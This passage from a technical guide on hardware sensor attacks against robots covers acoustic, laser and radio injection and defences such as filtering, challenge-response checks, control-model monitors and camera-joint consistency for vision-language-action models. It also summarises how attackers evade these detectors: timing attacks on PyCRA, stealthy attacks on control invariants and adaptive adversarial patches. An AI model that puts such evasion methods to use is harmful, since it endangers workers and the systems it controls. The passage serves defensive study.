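Designers can also add a second mass and subtract its signal, which cancels the effect of sound if it moves both masses equally. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite research suggesting that neither this nor a low-pass filter stops acoustic attacks. Trippel, Tu and their colleagues still recommend filters, and whether that advice holds depends on how strong the filter is and where it is placed.

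### A filter before the amplifier

A low-pass filter lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. In a common design, the share of the amplitude that remains at frequency f is

1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²ⁿ)

where f_c is the filter's limit and n is its order, which rises with the number of components. All the movements that the warehouse robot needs to measure are slower than 100 Hz, so the engineers set f_c to 100 Hz. The unwanted tone is the 5,002 Hz vibration from the earlier example, so f/f_c is about 50.

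Suppose the vibration looks like an acceleration that swings between +4 g and −4 g. The last column of the table shows the worst case, in which the attacker moves the tone to 5,000 Hz and aliasing turns the remainder into a constant value.

| Filter | Amplitude left | Remaining false acceleration | Speed error after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 g | 39 m/s |
| First-order | 2% | 0.08 g | 0.78 m/s |
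| Second-order | 0.04% | 0.0016 g | 0.016 m/s |

Whether 2% is small enough depends on what the robot does with the reading. If it uses the accelerometer only to detect collisions, and stops at readings above 1 g, a false reading of 0.08 g does no harm. If it adds up the readings to estimate its speed, the error can reach half its top speed within a second with the first-order filter. With the second-order filter, the same error would take about 50 seconds, which gives the wheel encoders time to correct it.

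The second-order filter delays the reading by about 2 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 3 mm. Lowering the filter's cutoff to 10 Hz would remove more of the tone, but it would also delay the reading ten times as long and could hide the short shock of a collision.

A filter in front of the amplifier also prevents clipping. In the earlier example, clipping turned the same vibration into a steady false reading. A first-order filter reduces that vibration to 0.08 g before it reaches the amplifier, too weak to clip. Trippel and colleagues note that some designs already filter before the amplifier. The filter needs extra parts, though not necessarily more power, and the amplifier boosts any electrical noise the filter adds.

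Microphones are harder to protect with a low-pass filter because the wanted and unwanted frequencies are closer together. A filter that passes speech up to 8,000 Hz leaves about 26% of a 30,000 Hz tone's amplitude if it is first-order, and 7% if it is second-order. The false speech is proportional to the square of that amplitude, so it falls to about 7% and 0.5% of its unfiltered level. But the filter can't remove false speech that nonlinearity in the transducer has already created.

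### A more capable amplifier

An amplifier with a wider range clips less easily. For accelerometers, Trippel and colleagues warn that it takes up more of the chip, uses more power and costs more. It can also make the readings coarser. With a 4,096-step ADC, a range of ±2 g gives steps of about 0.001 g, and ±8 g gives steps of about 0.004 g. A louder sound can still exceed the wider range, so the amplifier works best with a filter in front of it.

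A more linear amplifier helps protect a microphone against ultrasound. Reducing the amplifier's squared term to a tenth reduces the false speech to a tenth, so an attacker needs ten times the power to compensate. If a filter reduces the ultrasound's amplitude to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times the power, so a filter is the better choice where there is room for one. A linear amplifier does not help against a laser, because the false signal is already at audible frequencies when it reaches the amplifier.

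### A filter before the ADC

The ADC needs its own analog filter directly in front of it, because interference can enter the wires after the amplifier. A digital filter can't replace it. At 1,000 samples a second, an aliased 5,002 Hz tone produces the same samples as a real 2 Hz movement, so a digital filter that removes one also removes the other.

Faster sampling can make a digital filter useful. At 20,000 samples a second, a tone below 10,000 Hz appears at its true frequency, and software can remove it before reducing the data to 1,000 samples a second. Sampling faster uses more power, and anything above 10,000 Hz still needs an analog filter. For example, a gyroscope that resonates at 20,000 Hz would produce a steady false value at this sampling rate.

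Trippel and colleagues suggest three ways to keep an accelerometer's resonance out of the range where its filter is weak. Lowering the filter's cutoff frequency reduces the range of real vibrations that the sensor can measure, making the filter steeper requires many more components, and stiffening the springs reduces sensitivity.

### Changing when the ADC takes its samples

An attacker who uses aliasing to produce a steady false value has to match the sound to a regular sampling schedule. Trippel and colleagues propose two ways to break this match.

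In randomized sampling, the software waits for a random time before each sample. For a 5,000 Hz resonance, the delay is between 0 and 0.2 milliseconds, which is the length of one full vibration cycle. Each sample measures the mass at a random point in its swing. If the false value was a steady 1 g, the readings now scatter between 1 g below the true acceleration and 1 g above it, with a typical error of 0.71 g.

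The errors average out only gradually. The typical error of an average over N readings is

1 g / √(2N)

or about 0.07 g after 100 readings. This is still a third of the robot's greatest acceleration, and collecting the readings takes a tenth of a second. So randomized sampling turns a steady error into noise without restoring the true value of any single reading. The noise is far less harmful when the robot adds up the readings. After one second, the typical error in its speed estimate is about 0.22 m/s instead of 9.8 m/s.

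A sensor with several resonant frequencies needs a range of delays that covers whole cycles of each one. Trippel and colleagues base the range on the least common multiple of the frequencies, which appears to be a mistake. For resonances at 3,000 and 5,000 Hz, their formula gives a range of 0.067 milliseconds, only a third of a cycle at 5,000 Hz. Using the greatest common divisor instead gives 1 millisecond, which covers three full cycles at 3,000 Hz and five at 5,000 Hz.

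The second method, 180° out-of-phase sampling, takes two samples half a cycle apart and averages them. The vibration pushes one sample up as much as it pushes the other down, so the errors cancel, while the robot's real movement hardly changes in that time. This gives a nearly correct value at once, but only if the sound is close to the expected frequency. One of the tested accelerometers resonated from 2,200 to 6,600 Hz along one axis. If the delay were set for the middle of that range, a tone at either end would keep about 71% of its amplitude after averaging.

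Both methods visibly reduced a false signal in tests on two analog accelerometers, but they would help few of the other 15 affected models. Thirteen of those gave steady false values caused by clipping, which neither method removes. The other two were digital sensors with built-in ADCs, whose sampling times outside software usually can't control.

### Keeping interference out of the power supply

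A voltage regulator supplies the sensor with a steady voltage. The power supply rejection ratio (PSRR), given in decibels, measures how well a circuit resists changes in its supply. At 60 decibels, 100 millivolts of interference on the supply produce an error of 0.1 millivolts. At 20 decibels, the error is 10 millivolts, which the microphone in the earlier example would report as a sound of 94 decibels. Rejection usually gets worse at high frequencies, so a good PSRR at 100 Hz is weak evidence of good rejection at radio frequencies.

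Xiao and colleagues cite research that improved the ratio by changing the regulator's design. The robot's manufacturer can choose a regulator that performs well at high frequencies and put a filter where the charging cable enters the body.

Neither measure fully protects against interference on the ground line, where the error comes from a mismatch between the amplifier's two inputs. Cutting the mismatch from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the error from 10 millivolts to 1 millivolt per volt of interference.

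### Comparing coverage and burden

Xiao and colleagues rate these measures in their 2026 review. "All four" in the table means sound, lasers, radio waves and interference through cables.

| Measure | Attacks it can address | Cost | Effect on normal use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | All four | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A transducer with a narrower response | Sound, lasers, radio | Low | Low | Medium |
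| Better filters | All four | Medium | Medium | High |
| A more linear amplifier | All four | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Protection against aliasing at the ADC | All four | Low | Low | Low |
| Randomization, including of sampling times | All four | Low | Medium | Low |
| Better power supply rejection | Radio, cables | Low | Low | Medium |
| Better matching of the amplifier's inputs | Radio, cables | Medium | Low | High |

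The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, and a measure that applies to a kind of attack may stop only some of those attacks. Filters count as a defense against lasers, for example, but a microphone's filter has to let through the audible signal that a laser produces. The ratings are also more useful to sensor designers than to buyers. A narrower transducer response may be cheap to include in a new design, but a robot company can't add it to a finished chip. Filters and linear amplifiers require expert knowledge, according to the same review.

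Most of these defenses deal with one component at a time. Xiao and colleagues suggest simulating the transducer and circuits together to find weaknesses in how they interact. They also propose putting several transducers with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one unaffected.

### Protecting a sensor that the team can't redesign

A company that buys finished sensors can still add damping around them, and Tu and colleagues note that this also works for sensors already in use. Many digital motion sensors let software choose among several filter limits and sampling rates. If the filter setting controls an analog filter, the lowest limit that still captures the robot's movements is usually best. A setting that only changes a digital filter after the ADC doesn't remove aliased signals.

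| Sensor on the robot | What the team can add | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones | A bent, light-absorbing sound path and a cover that weakens ultrasound | Very strong light; audible speech from a loudspeaker |
| IMU | Damping, a better mounting direction and a lower filter limit | Loud sound close to the robot |
| Wheel encoders | Short, shielded cables and a partial magnetic shield | A strong magnet held near the wheel |
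| Camera | A shielded data cable; a fixed lens instead of the stabilizer | Bright or flickering light through the lens |
| Laser distance sensor | A hood that narrows its view, and a filter for its laser's color | Laser pulses of the same color from ahead |

Xiao and colleagues ask manufacturers to state known weaknesses in the datasheets of older sensors that they can't redesign. Until manufacturers do, the team has to keep its own record of weaknesses, with measurements from before and after each change. Assembly can create new resonances and ways for radio waves to enter. For example, a metal cover that blocks radio interference might vibrate at a frequency that disturbs the IMU.

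## Checking a reading before the system uses it

Some unintended signals get past every cover and filter, but engineers can still compare each reading with what a real input would produce. The simplest checks take a few lines of code. Others need access to the raw signal, an extra part, control over what the sensor emits, or a model of how the robot moves. It makes sense to start with the simple checks and add another only if a dangerous false reading still passes.

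### Limits on value and rate of change

The first check uses limits from the inventory of the warehouse robot's sensors. The software flags any reading that is outside the possible range or that differs from the previous reading by more than the robot could have changed in that time. The robot needs at least 0.5 seconds to reach its top turning speed of 90° per second. At 50 readings a second, its turning speed can change by at most 3.6° per second between readings, so the limit is that figure plus a margin for noise. The same calculation gives 0.04 m/s for the change in a wheel's speed between readings.

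| False reading | Within the range? | Within the rate limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 7.9 g | No | No, if it appears suddenly |
| Constant rotation of 0.5° per second | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation swinging between −10° and +10° per second, twice a second | Yes | Yes (changes by up to 2.5° per second) |
| The same swing, five times a second | Yes | No (changes by up to 6.2° per second) |
| Wheel speed that suddenly reads 0.3 m/s too low | Yes | No |

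In the last case, if the software keeps comparing new readings with the last speed it accepted, the permitted change grows by 0.04 m/s with every reading. After eight readings, or 0.16 seconds, it accepts the false speed. The software should therefore record the jump as a warning as well as discarding the readings. If an attacker introduces the error gradually, the software neither rejects the readings nor records a warning.

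Too little change can be suspicious as well. A sensor that repeats exactly the same value may be saturated, or a software fault may be repeating an old reading. If noise makes two successive readings of the distance sensor equal only half the time, twenty readings in a row would all match by chance about once in 500,000 attempts.

### Traces that injection leaves in the raw signal

A false reading with a believable value may still have an unusual waveform. The software needs the raw samples, before any filtering or averaging, to check the waveform.

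Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech leaves a component that follows s², the square of the speech. Part of it lies at frequencies where voices have almost no energy. If a stretch of speech is a tone whose loudness changes, s = A(t) cos ωt, then

s²/2 = A²/4 + (A²/4) cos 2ωt

The second term is the extra harmonic. The first has no tone and rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, typically a few times a second. A detector can calculate A² from the speech and test whether the part of the recording below about 50 Hz follows it. The low rumble of a passing forklift doesn't rise and fall with the syllables.

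This test needs a microphone that records very low frequencies. Many audio circuits remove them, and a simple high-pass filter with a 100 Hz cutoff leaves only 4% of a 4 Hz signal. The test also misses ultrasound shaped to cancel the s² term.

Another sign of an ultrasound attack is a shift in the average voltage at the ADC, provided the circuit preserves constant voltages. The shift occurs when the attacker turns on the ultrasound, possibly before the first word. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace this offset to the even powers in an amplifier's response.

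A laser aimed at a voice-controlled robot's microphone can pass for a spoken order, but a narrow beam reaches only one microphone in the array. When a worker speaks 1 m from the nearest microphone, the sound is only about 0.8 decibels weaker at a microphone 10 cm farther away. The robot could therefore reject an order if the signal levels at its loudest and quietest microphones differ by more than 6 decibels, a factor of two in amplitude.

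This rule would reject a real command from someone whose mouth was 5 cm from one microphone. It would also reject every command if dirt blocked a microphone's port, but the software can recognize that fault because a blocked microphone is quiet for all sounds. The smart speaker in the 2024 laser study carried out commands when lasers lit four neighboring microphones out of six. Comparing all six levels would have exposed the two unlit microphones, but it would not catch an attacker who lit all six.

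Software can check a motion sensor for aliasing by briefly changing the sampling rate. If the rate rises from 1,000 to 1,010 samples a second, the false 2 Hz movement in the earlier example shifts to 48 Hz, while a real 2 Hz movement would stay at 2 Hz. The test doesn't detect a constant false value from a clipped amplifier.

### A dummy sensor

A dummy sensor receives the same interference as the real one but can't respond to the quantity being measured. The warehouse robot could have a fifth microphone with the same amplifier and wire length as the others, but with its port sealed. A spoken order should appear in the four open microphones and barely in the fifth. If it appears in all five at similar strength, it probably came through the wiring.

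The dummy is better at detecting interference than at removing it. Suppose the real microphone outputs s + e, where s is speech and e is interference, and the dummy outputs k·e. Subtracting the dummy's output would recover the speech if k were always 1, but k depends on frequency and on the exact position of the wires. If k is 0.8, subtracting leaves a fifth of the interference, which may still be loud enough for the speech model to recognize.

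There is indirect evidence that a dummy of the same model would respond like the real sensor. In the accelerometer and laser tests described earlier, two samples of each model behaved very similarly. But the casing can change the size of a false reading, so engineers have to measure k on the finished robot.

The sealed port also keeps out light and most ultrasound, so the dummy microphone misses both. To detect them, the robot would need a light sensor beside the ports and a microphone that responds only to ultrasound. A dummy accelerometer is harder to make because the moving mass that responds to sound also responds to acceleration. Instead, a small microphone next to the IMU could detect sound near the IMU's resonant frequencies.

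Some sensors can briefly serve as their own dummy sensor. If a transducer gives no signal without a supply voltage, the software can switch that voltage off at unpredictable times. Any signal that remains must come from the wires or the amplifier. This costs less than adding a sensor, but the robot gets no measurement while the voltage is off.

### Silent moments for an active sensor

When an active sensor, such as a lidar, stops emitting, its receiver should go quiet too. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extend a method built on this idea. They call it PyCRA, for physical challenge-response authentication, and first published it in 2015. On an infrared drop counter, it would work like this:

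1. The lamp shines, and the receiver measures its light as usual.
2. At a random moment that outsiders can't predict, the lamp goes dark.
3. The receiver's output should fall to the level of background light and noise.
4. If it stays higher, the light must come from somewhere else, and the software raises an alarm.

An attacker who shines a laser steadily at the receiver can't predict when the sensor will next switch off its own light, so the receiver detects light when there should be none. PyCRA would have detected the constant beam that made one infusion pump deliver too much medicine. Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated the method on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed, and on radio identification tags.

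For step 4, the software could compare a single sample with a limit, but a weak false signal might hide in the noise. A chi-squared detector combines several samples:

g = Σ (rᵢ/σ)²

Here rᵢ is the difference between sample i and the expected dark level, and σ is the typical size of the noise. With 20 samples and ordinary random noise, g averages 20 and exceeds 45 about once in a thousand dark moments. A constant false signal of 2σ raises the average to 100.

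In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely. They object that the lamp's light also reaches the attacker. Only the timing of the dark moments is secret, and an attacker who sees the lamp go dark can stop the false signal. The system detects the false signal only if it takes a sample before the signal stops.

Whether PyCRA detects an attack depends on whether it takes a sample before the attacker can react. At 200,000 samples a second, the rate PyCRA's inventors used, the system takes a sample every 5 microseconds. In *Sampling Race*, the attacker's circuit could react in 2.8 microseconds, so the false light was gone before the next sample. The chi-squared detector can't detect the attack if none of its samples contain the false light.

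Shoukry and colleagues proposed a "confusion phase", during which the sensor emits so weakly that an attacker has trouble recognizing a challenge. Shin and colleagues answered that the attacker can react when the light starts to dim, before it goes fully dark. Sampling every microsecond would expose their circuit, but a faster circuit would still escape detection. Keeping the attacker farther away would hardly help, because light travels 1.5 km in 5 microseconds.

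PyCRA remains useful against stray light and against attackers who can't react quickly enough when the emitter switches off. A supplier who offers it should state the sampling interval, because it determines how quickly an attacker must react to avoid detection. Longer or more frequent periods with the emitter off give the software more chances to detect a false signal, but leave the controller without measurements for more of the time.

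### Comparing a reading with the robot's own commands

The robot's software knows what it has told the motors to do, so it can predict what the sensors should report next. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call such predictions control invariants. Their equations describe the vehicle's physics and its control program together:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ
yₖ = Cxₖ + Duₖ

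The vector x is the vehicle's state, such as its speed and angle, u is the target set by the navigation software, and y is the predicted measurement. The matrices A, B, C and D hold the numbers that describe a particular vehicle. Choi and colleagues found these numbers by recording test missions and fitting the equations to the data. Vehicles of the same type, such as four-rotor drones, use the same equations with different numbers.

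The equations for the warehouse robot's speed might be xₖ₊₁ = 0.96xₖ + 0.04uₖ and yₖ = xₖ. If the robot is standing still and the target becomes 1 m/s, the next three predicted speeds are 0.04, 0.078 and 0.115 m/s. If the encoders keep reading zero, the gap between prediction and reading grows each time.

One gap is not enough for an alarm, because a gust of wind or a bump can cause it. The monitoring code adds up the gaps during a fixed period, called a window, raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, and starts again from zero when the window ends. (The simplified code in the paper adds positive and negative gaps as they are, so a reading that swings equally both ways would cancel out. An engineer who copies the idea should add the sizes of the gaps.)

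Choi and colleagues inserted the check into 11 vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. It detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted control settings, with no false alarms in normal operation. When sound disturbed a drone's gyroscope, the measured angle swung widely while the predicted angle changed much less. The check added less than 2.3% to the software's running time and needed no new hardware.

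They assumed that an outside attacker can't know the controller's internal state precisely enough to send readings that fit the prediction. But a small error can pass the check without fitting the prediction exactly. Suppose the robot adds up the differences between measured and predicted turning speed over every 100 readings and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 50° per second. Ignoring noise, a false rotation of 0.4° per second brings the total to only 40° per second, so it never triggers the alarm. If nothing else corrects the heading, it is wrong by 24° after a minute.

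Feedback can hide even a large error. If the encoders read 0.3 m/s too low, the robot settles at a true speed of 1.3 m/s and a reading of 1 m/s. The model also predicts 1 m/s, because that is the target. The reading and the prediction differ only while the controller reacts, and they may hardly differ at all if the error grows slowly. A better check also compares the measured speed with the motor voltage, since a motor needs roughly 30% more voltage to turn 30% faster under the same load. The check would still have to allow for heavy crates, which increase the load.

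In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) used simulators, a real drone and a real rover to test attacks designed to stay hidden from checks that use a control model. The checks didn't detect the attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or miss its destination by a wide margin. This is strong evidence against relying on such a check alone. Choi and colleagues' results show that the check works when attackers don't adapt to it, so it still covers much accidental interference. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents a later approach that raises an alarm, diagnoses the attack and recovers from it.

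### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can reveal errors that the robot's own commands can't. When the robot turns, its outer wheel moves faster than its inner one, so the encoders provide a second measurement of rotation:

ω = (v_R − v_L)/b

Here v_R and v_L are the speeds of the right and left wheels, and b is the distance between them. If b is 0.5 m and each wheel speed has a typical error of 5 mm/s, the calculated rotation rate has a typical error of about 0.8° per second. The gyroscope's error of 0.1° per second adds little to this.

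If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, a limit of 2.7° per second on the difference between the two measurements gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. Averaging over a longer period allows a stricter limit but delays the alarm. The last column shows how far a steady error just under the limit could turn the heading in a minute.

| Averaging time | Limit on the difference | Heading error after one minute |
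|---|---|---|
| One reading | 2.7° per second | 161° |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.85° per second | 51° |
| 1 second | 0.38° per second | 23° |
| 10 seconds | 0.12° per second | 7° |

Averaging reduces only random errors. If one wheel is 1% larger than the other, the encoders show a false rotation of about 1.7° per second at top speed, however long the software averages. The limit in the last row is realistic only if the wheels' diameters match to within about 0.07%. Tires wear and crates press unevenly on them, so engineers have to choose a looser limit or recalibrate often.

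A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the software can use the two that agree, provided the same interference can't affect both. It should compare the readings before fusing them, because a dominant sensor can pull the combined estimate toward its own error.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

Many robot arms appear in their own camera images, and their joint sensors also measure where each part of the arm is (proprioception). *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the camera images with the joint measurements to detect false images.

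The joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera determine where the arm should appear in the image. The vision part of a VLA model divides the image into small squares and describes each with a list of numbers, called features. Wang and colleagues collected features from clean training images, separately for squares that showed the arm and squares that showed the background. They then scored each new square by how much better it fitted the arm than the background, and turned the scores into shares p that add up to 1. The detector calculates

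D = √(Σ pₖdₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If the model sees the arm only where the joints place it, D is close to zero. If 10% of the total share lies on a printed patch eight squares away, D is about 2.5. At 50%, it is about 5.7.

The group tested the detector in the LIBERO simulator with the models OpenVLA and π0. Most of the tests used printed patches, which an attacker can design on a public model and then use against a robot doing a different task. These patches tend to create arm-like features in the wrong place or suppress the features of the real arm.

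Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector averaged between 0.986 and 0.999 on the patches. In another test, the researchers added a picture of a second robot arm. Five detectors that used only the image averaged between 0.48 and 0.78 because the added arm looked natural, while the comparison with the joints scored 0.97 for OpenVLA and 0.95 for π0. Its advantage was smaller for patches, where one image-only detector did as well or slightly better on π0.

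On a real robot arm, OpenVLA completed its task in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. The detector flagged the patch in all 20 attacked trials. When the software also ignored the suspicious squares, the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 trials.

Wang and colleagues then ran two adaptive tests, in which the attacker designed the patch to avoid detection. In one, the patch had to leave the features of the real arm mostly unchanged. In the other, the attacker knew the formula for D and tried to keep D low while still causing wrong actions. In both tests, the patch remained harmful and detectable when the attacker put little weight on hiding it, but did little more damage than random noise when the attacker put a lot of weight on hiding it.

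This is better evidence than tests with fixed attacks, but it comes from one method of designing patches, one model and one suite of simulated tasks. A different method might find a patch that is both harmful and hidden. The group also acknowledges that a patch can change how the model sees an object without affecting its view of the arm. D would then stay low, even if the object were a person.

The study didn't test laser light, sound on a stabilizer or radio interference. Some of these might shift or hide the arm in the image and so raise D. The group's tests with a turned camera give some support for this. When the view shifted by 3°, the detector scored about 0.85 to 0.88, and at 5° or more it scored at least 0.94. But a laser that blinds only the part of the image where a worker stands might leave D unchanged.

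The method also assumes the joint readings are accurate. If an attacker uses a magnet to alter a joint sensor's reading, the mismatch may still trigger an alarm, but the software would wrongly identify the camera as the faulty sensor.

The warehouse robot itself isn't in view of its forward-facing camera, so its engineers could instead compare the changing image with the speed measured by the wheel encoders. At 1.5 m/s, a shelf 6 m ahead should look a third larger after one second. If it grows much less, the camera or the encoders are wrong, or the wheels are slipping.

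### How often a check raises a false alarm

A false-alarm rate that looks small for a single check can be far too high for a working robot. Software that checks a reading 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the robot will average 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. Staff would soon ignore the alarms or turn them off.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three suspicious readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the expected number per hour is

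180,000 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,600 hours. The robot has to wait for two more readings, which adds 40 milliseconds. At top speed it travels 6 cm in that time.

Errors in successive checks are seldom independent, because their causes usually last much longer than the 20 milliseconds between checks. A bump in the floor may shake the IMU for a fifth of a second, or ten readings, and low sun can blind the camera for minutes. Averaging makes the errors even less independent, because two successive checks that each average the last second of data share 98% of their readings.

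Suppose a false alarm is followed by another half the time, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 180 false alarms an hour then come in about 90 runs, averaging two alarms each. A quarter of these runs reach three, so the robot still gets about 22 alarms an hour, more than 100,000 times as many as if the errors were independent.

Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate for the complete rule, including the three in a row, during normal work and over enough hours. If no false alarm occurs in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T an hour (with 95% confidence). Showing that a robot gives less than one false alarm in 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours without any. The strength of Choi and colleagues' result of zero false alarms likewise depends on how many hours of driving it covers.

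Wang and colleagues chose their alarm threshold without using any attacks, by keeping false alarms below 5% on clean images with random noise patches added. The detector then flagged 97.8% of the attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0. It also flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of the clean images, which at ten images a second would mean about 610 and 320 false alarms an hour. A robot that stopped for each one would get little done, so the method would need a rule that combines several images before it could control an emergency stop.

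### False signals that fit the model

Every check in this section compares readings with a model of genuine readings. The model may be a simple range, a set of equations or a collection of features from clean images. A false signal that fits the model passes, even if the check works as designed. Engineers also have to make the model accept genuine readings affected by heavy crates, worn tires and low sun, and each allowance widens the range of false readings that can pass.

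Using several checks lets fewer false signals through, because a signal has to pass all of them at once. A laser attack on the robot's microphones might have to produce similar levels in all four, with believable delays, without the light sensor beside the ports detecting anything unusual. Still, Xiao and colleagues conclude that feedback control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception can't completely defend a system, either alone or as general features of its design.

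The value of a check depends on the worst harm a signal can still cause after passing it. With a strict limit on the gyroscope, an attacker can cause only a slow drift, which the system can later correct using landmarks. But a good recording of a worker's voice, played through a loudspeaker at head height, passes every microphone check described here and opens the gate as far as the worker's own voice would.

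## Choosing what the system may do with an unconfirmed reading

When a check raises an alarm, the system must still send the warehouse robot's motors a command. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* points out that a vehicle can crash even after its software detects an attack. A drone that lands at the first alarm may come down somewhere dangerous or in the attacker's hands. The warehouse robot could stop in a forklift lane, or in the gateway, where it would keep the gate from closing. An attacker who just wants to halt the warehouse would only need to trigger an alarm that stops the robot.

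Adding a second program to block unsafe commands doesn't remove the difficulty. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that such safeguards must themselves rely on unreliable or deliberately misleading measurements. A good recording of a worker's voice also raises no alarm. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance what evidence the system needs before each action, whether or not a check flags the reading.

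### Matching evidence to harm

The engineers can work through the robot's actions in four steps:

1. Write down the worst result if the reading behind the action is false.
2. Ask whether a later reading could still prevent that result.
3. Set the number of independent confirmations. Minor harm needs none. Serious harm that a later reading can still prevent needs one, and serious harm that no later reading can prevent needs two.
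4. Name the fallback, which is what the robot does if a confirmation is missing, and check that the fallback is safe too.

A simple calculation shows why the number should rise with the harm. Let q be the probability that an order is false, H the harm of obeying a false order, and C the cost of refusing a real one. Obeying is better on average if

q/(1 − q) < C/H

Suppose refusing a real order to open the gate causes a one-minute delay, and the company considers a stranger in the building as bad as a week of delay, or 10,080 minutes. The system should then open the gate only if the odds that the order is false are below 1 to 10,080. If one order in 100 is false, the odds start at 1 to 99. Passing a confirmation that lets through every real order but only one false order in 20 lowers them to 1 to 1,980. Passing a second one lowers them to 1 to 39,600, which is low enough to open the gate.

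These odds hold only if the two confirmations fail independently. For a deliberate attack, the engineers should count the separate actions an attacker would have to take. Four microphones that agree count as one source of evidence if a single loudspeaker can cause a false reading in all of them.

| Action | Harm if the reading is false | Can a later reading prevent it? | Confirmations beyond the first reading | Fallback |
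|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the word "stop" | A short delay | Yes | None | None needed |
| Drive at up to 0.3 m/s | A light bump | Yes | None | Stop |
| Turn in an aisle | A damaged shelf | Yes | One: the wheel encoders agree with the gyroscope | Slow to 0.3 m/s and steer by landmarks |
| Drive at 1.5 m/s | An injury | Usually | One: the camera and the distance sensor both show a clear path | Slow to 0.3 m/s, then stop |
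| Restart after an emergency stop | An injury to someone touching the robot | No | Two: a clear camera image and a worker's button press | Stay stopped |
| Open the gate | A stranger enters | No | Two: a badge at the gate and approval on another worker's handset | Keep the gate closed |

Either the camera or the distance sensor can slow the robot on its own, but both must show a clear path before it drives at full speed. This makes it easy for an attacker to slow the robot, which the company accepts because a delay does less harm than a collision. The last fallback also needs a check, because a gate that people might need to escape through in a fire must open by hand from the inside.

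### How long each response stays safe

Suppose the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s with 50 cm of free space on each side, and its last trustworthy distance reading was 6 m. It brakes at 2 m/s². The table shows how long the robot has before it hits something or can no longer brake in time.

| Response | What it relies on | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gyroscope and steer by the wheel encoders | Wheels of equal size | 4.7 s if one wheel is 1% larger |
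| Hold the last distance | Nothing changing ahead | 3.6 s for a still object, 1.4 s for a person walking toward the robot |
| Reconstruct the distance from the last reading and the wheel speed | True wheel speeds and nothing else moving | Until the robot stops short of a still object, but still 1.4 s for a walking person |
| Slow to 0.3 m/s | Working brakes | 19 s for a still object, 3 s for a walking person |
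| Ask a person | Someone who answers in time | Only as long as the robot is safe while it waits |
| Stop | Working brakes and a safe place to stand | As long as the place stays safe, after 0.75 s of braking |

A person who steps in from the side can shorten any of the driving times to almost nothing. So if the robot loses its distance reading, it should slow down at once and stop within about a second, unless the camera still gives it a clear view. Asking a person works at the gate, where the robot can wait, but not while it is moving.

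Holding the last value can also fail because that value may already be false. In the tests for *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, a gradual attack on a vehicle's GPS could stay undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. The paper's method, DeLorean, therefore keeps enough history to include readings from before the attack.

### Waiting, backing up or carrying on

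The right response can depend on something the robot doesn't know. Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, simulated drones that lost their camera images. The images returned either after eight seconds or only when the drone left a dark zone 1.35 m long. At first, the drone's own data looked the same in both cases. The table shows how many of 96 flights completed the route and ended with an accurate position estimate.

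| Response | Timed blackout | Dark zone |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | 70 | 69 |
| Stop and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Stop, back up about 0.5 m, then continue | 92 | 70 |
| The same, with a map stored before the blackout | 93 | 85 |

If the images return when the drone backs up, the blackout depends on position, and the drone can prepare to cross the zone. If they don't, the drone waits six seconds and then continues. Recovery delayed the flights by roughly 9 to 14 seconds.

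Without images, the error in the drone's position estimate grew to about 8 cm after four seconds and 25 to 30 cm after seven, with little difference between the responses. Stopping or backing up helped because the drone saw familiar surroundings when its images returned, and could then remove all but 2 to 8% of the error. A drone that came out on the far side of the dark zone saw new surroundings and sometimes kept most of its error, which the stored map then helped to correct.

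The warehouse robot could use the same test if low sun blinds its camera at one spot, or if a laser reaches it only along one aisle. But it would need a trustworthy view behind it before backing up. The simulated drones flew a circle without obstacles at about 0.2 m/s. They lost their images rather than receiving false ones, so the results don't show what to do about a believable but false image of an empty aisle.

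### How well recovery methods work

Recovery software tries to keep a vehicle going by replacing suspect readings. DeLorean identifies which sensors are under attack and replaces only their readings with estimates from its history. Its developers compared it with three earlier methods in simulation. One, SSR, replaces sensor readings with a model's predictions. It completed 64% of missions with one type of sensor under attack, 20% with two and none with three or more. The table compares DeLorean with the other two. PID-Piper uses a learned model to correct the motor commands. LQR-O stops using all sensors as soon as an alarm sounds and relies on the history alone.

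| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper: missions completed | LQR-O: missions completed | DeLorean: missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

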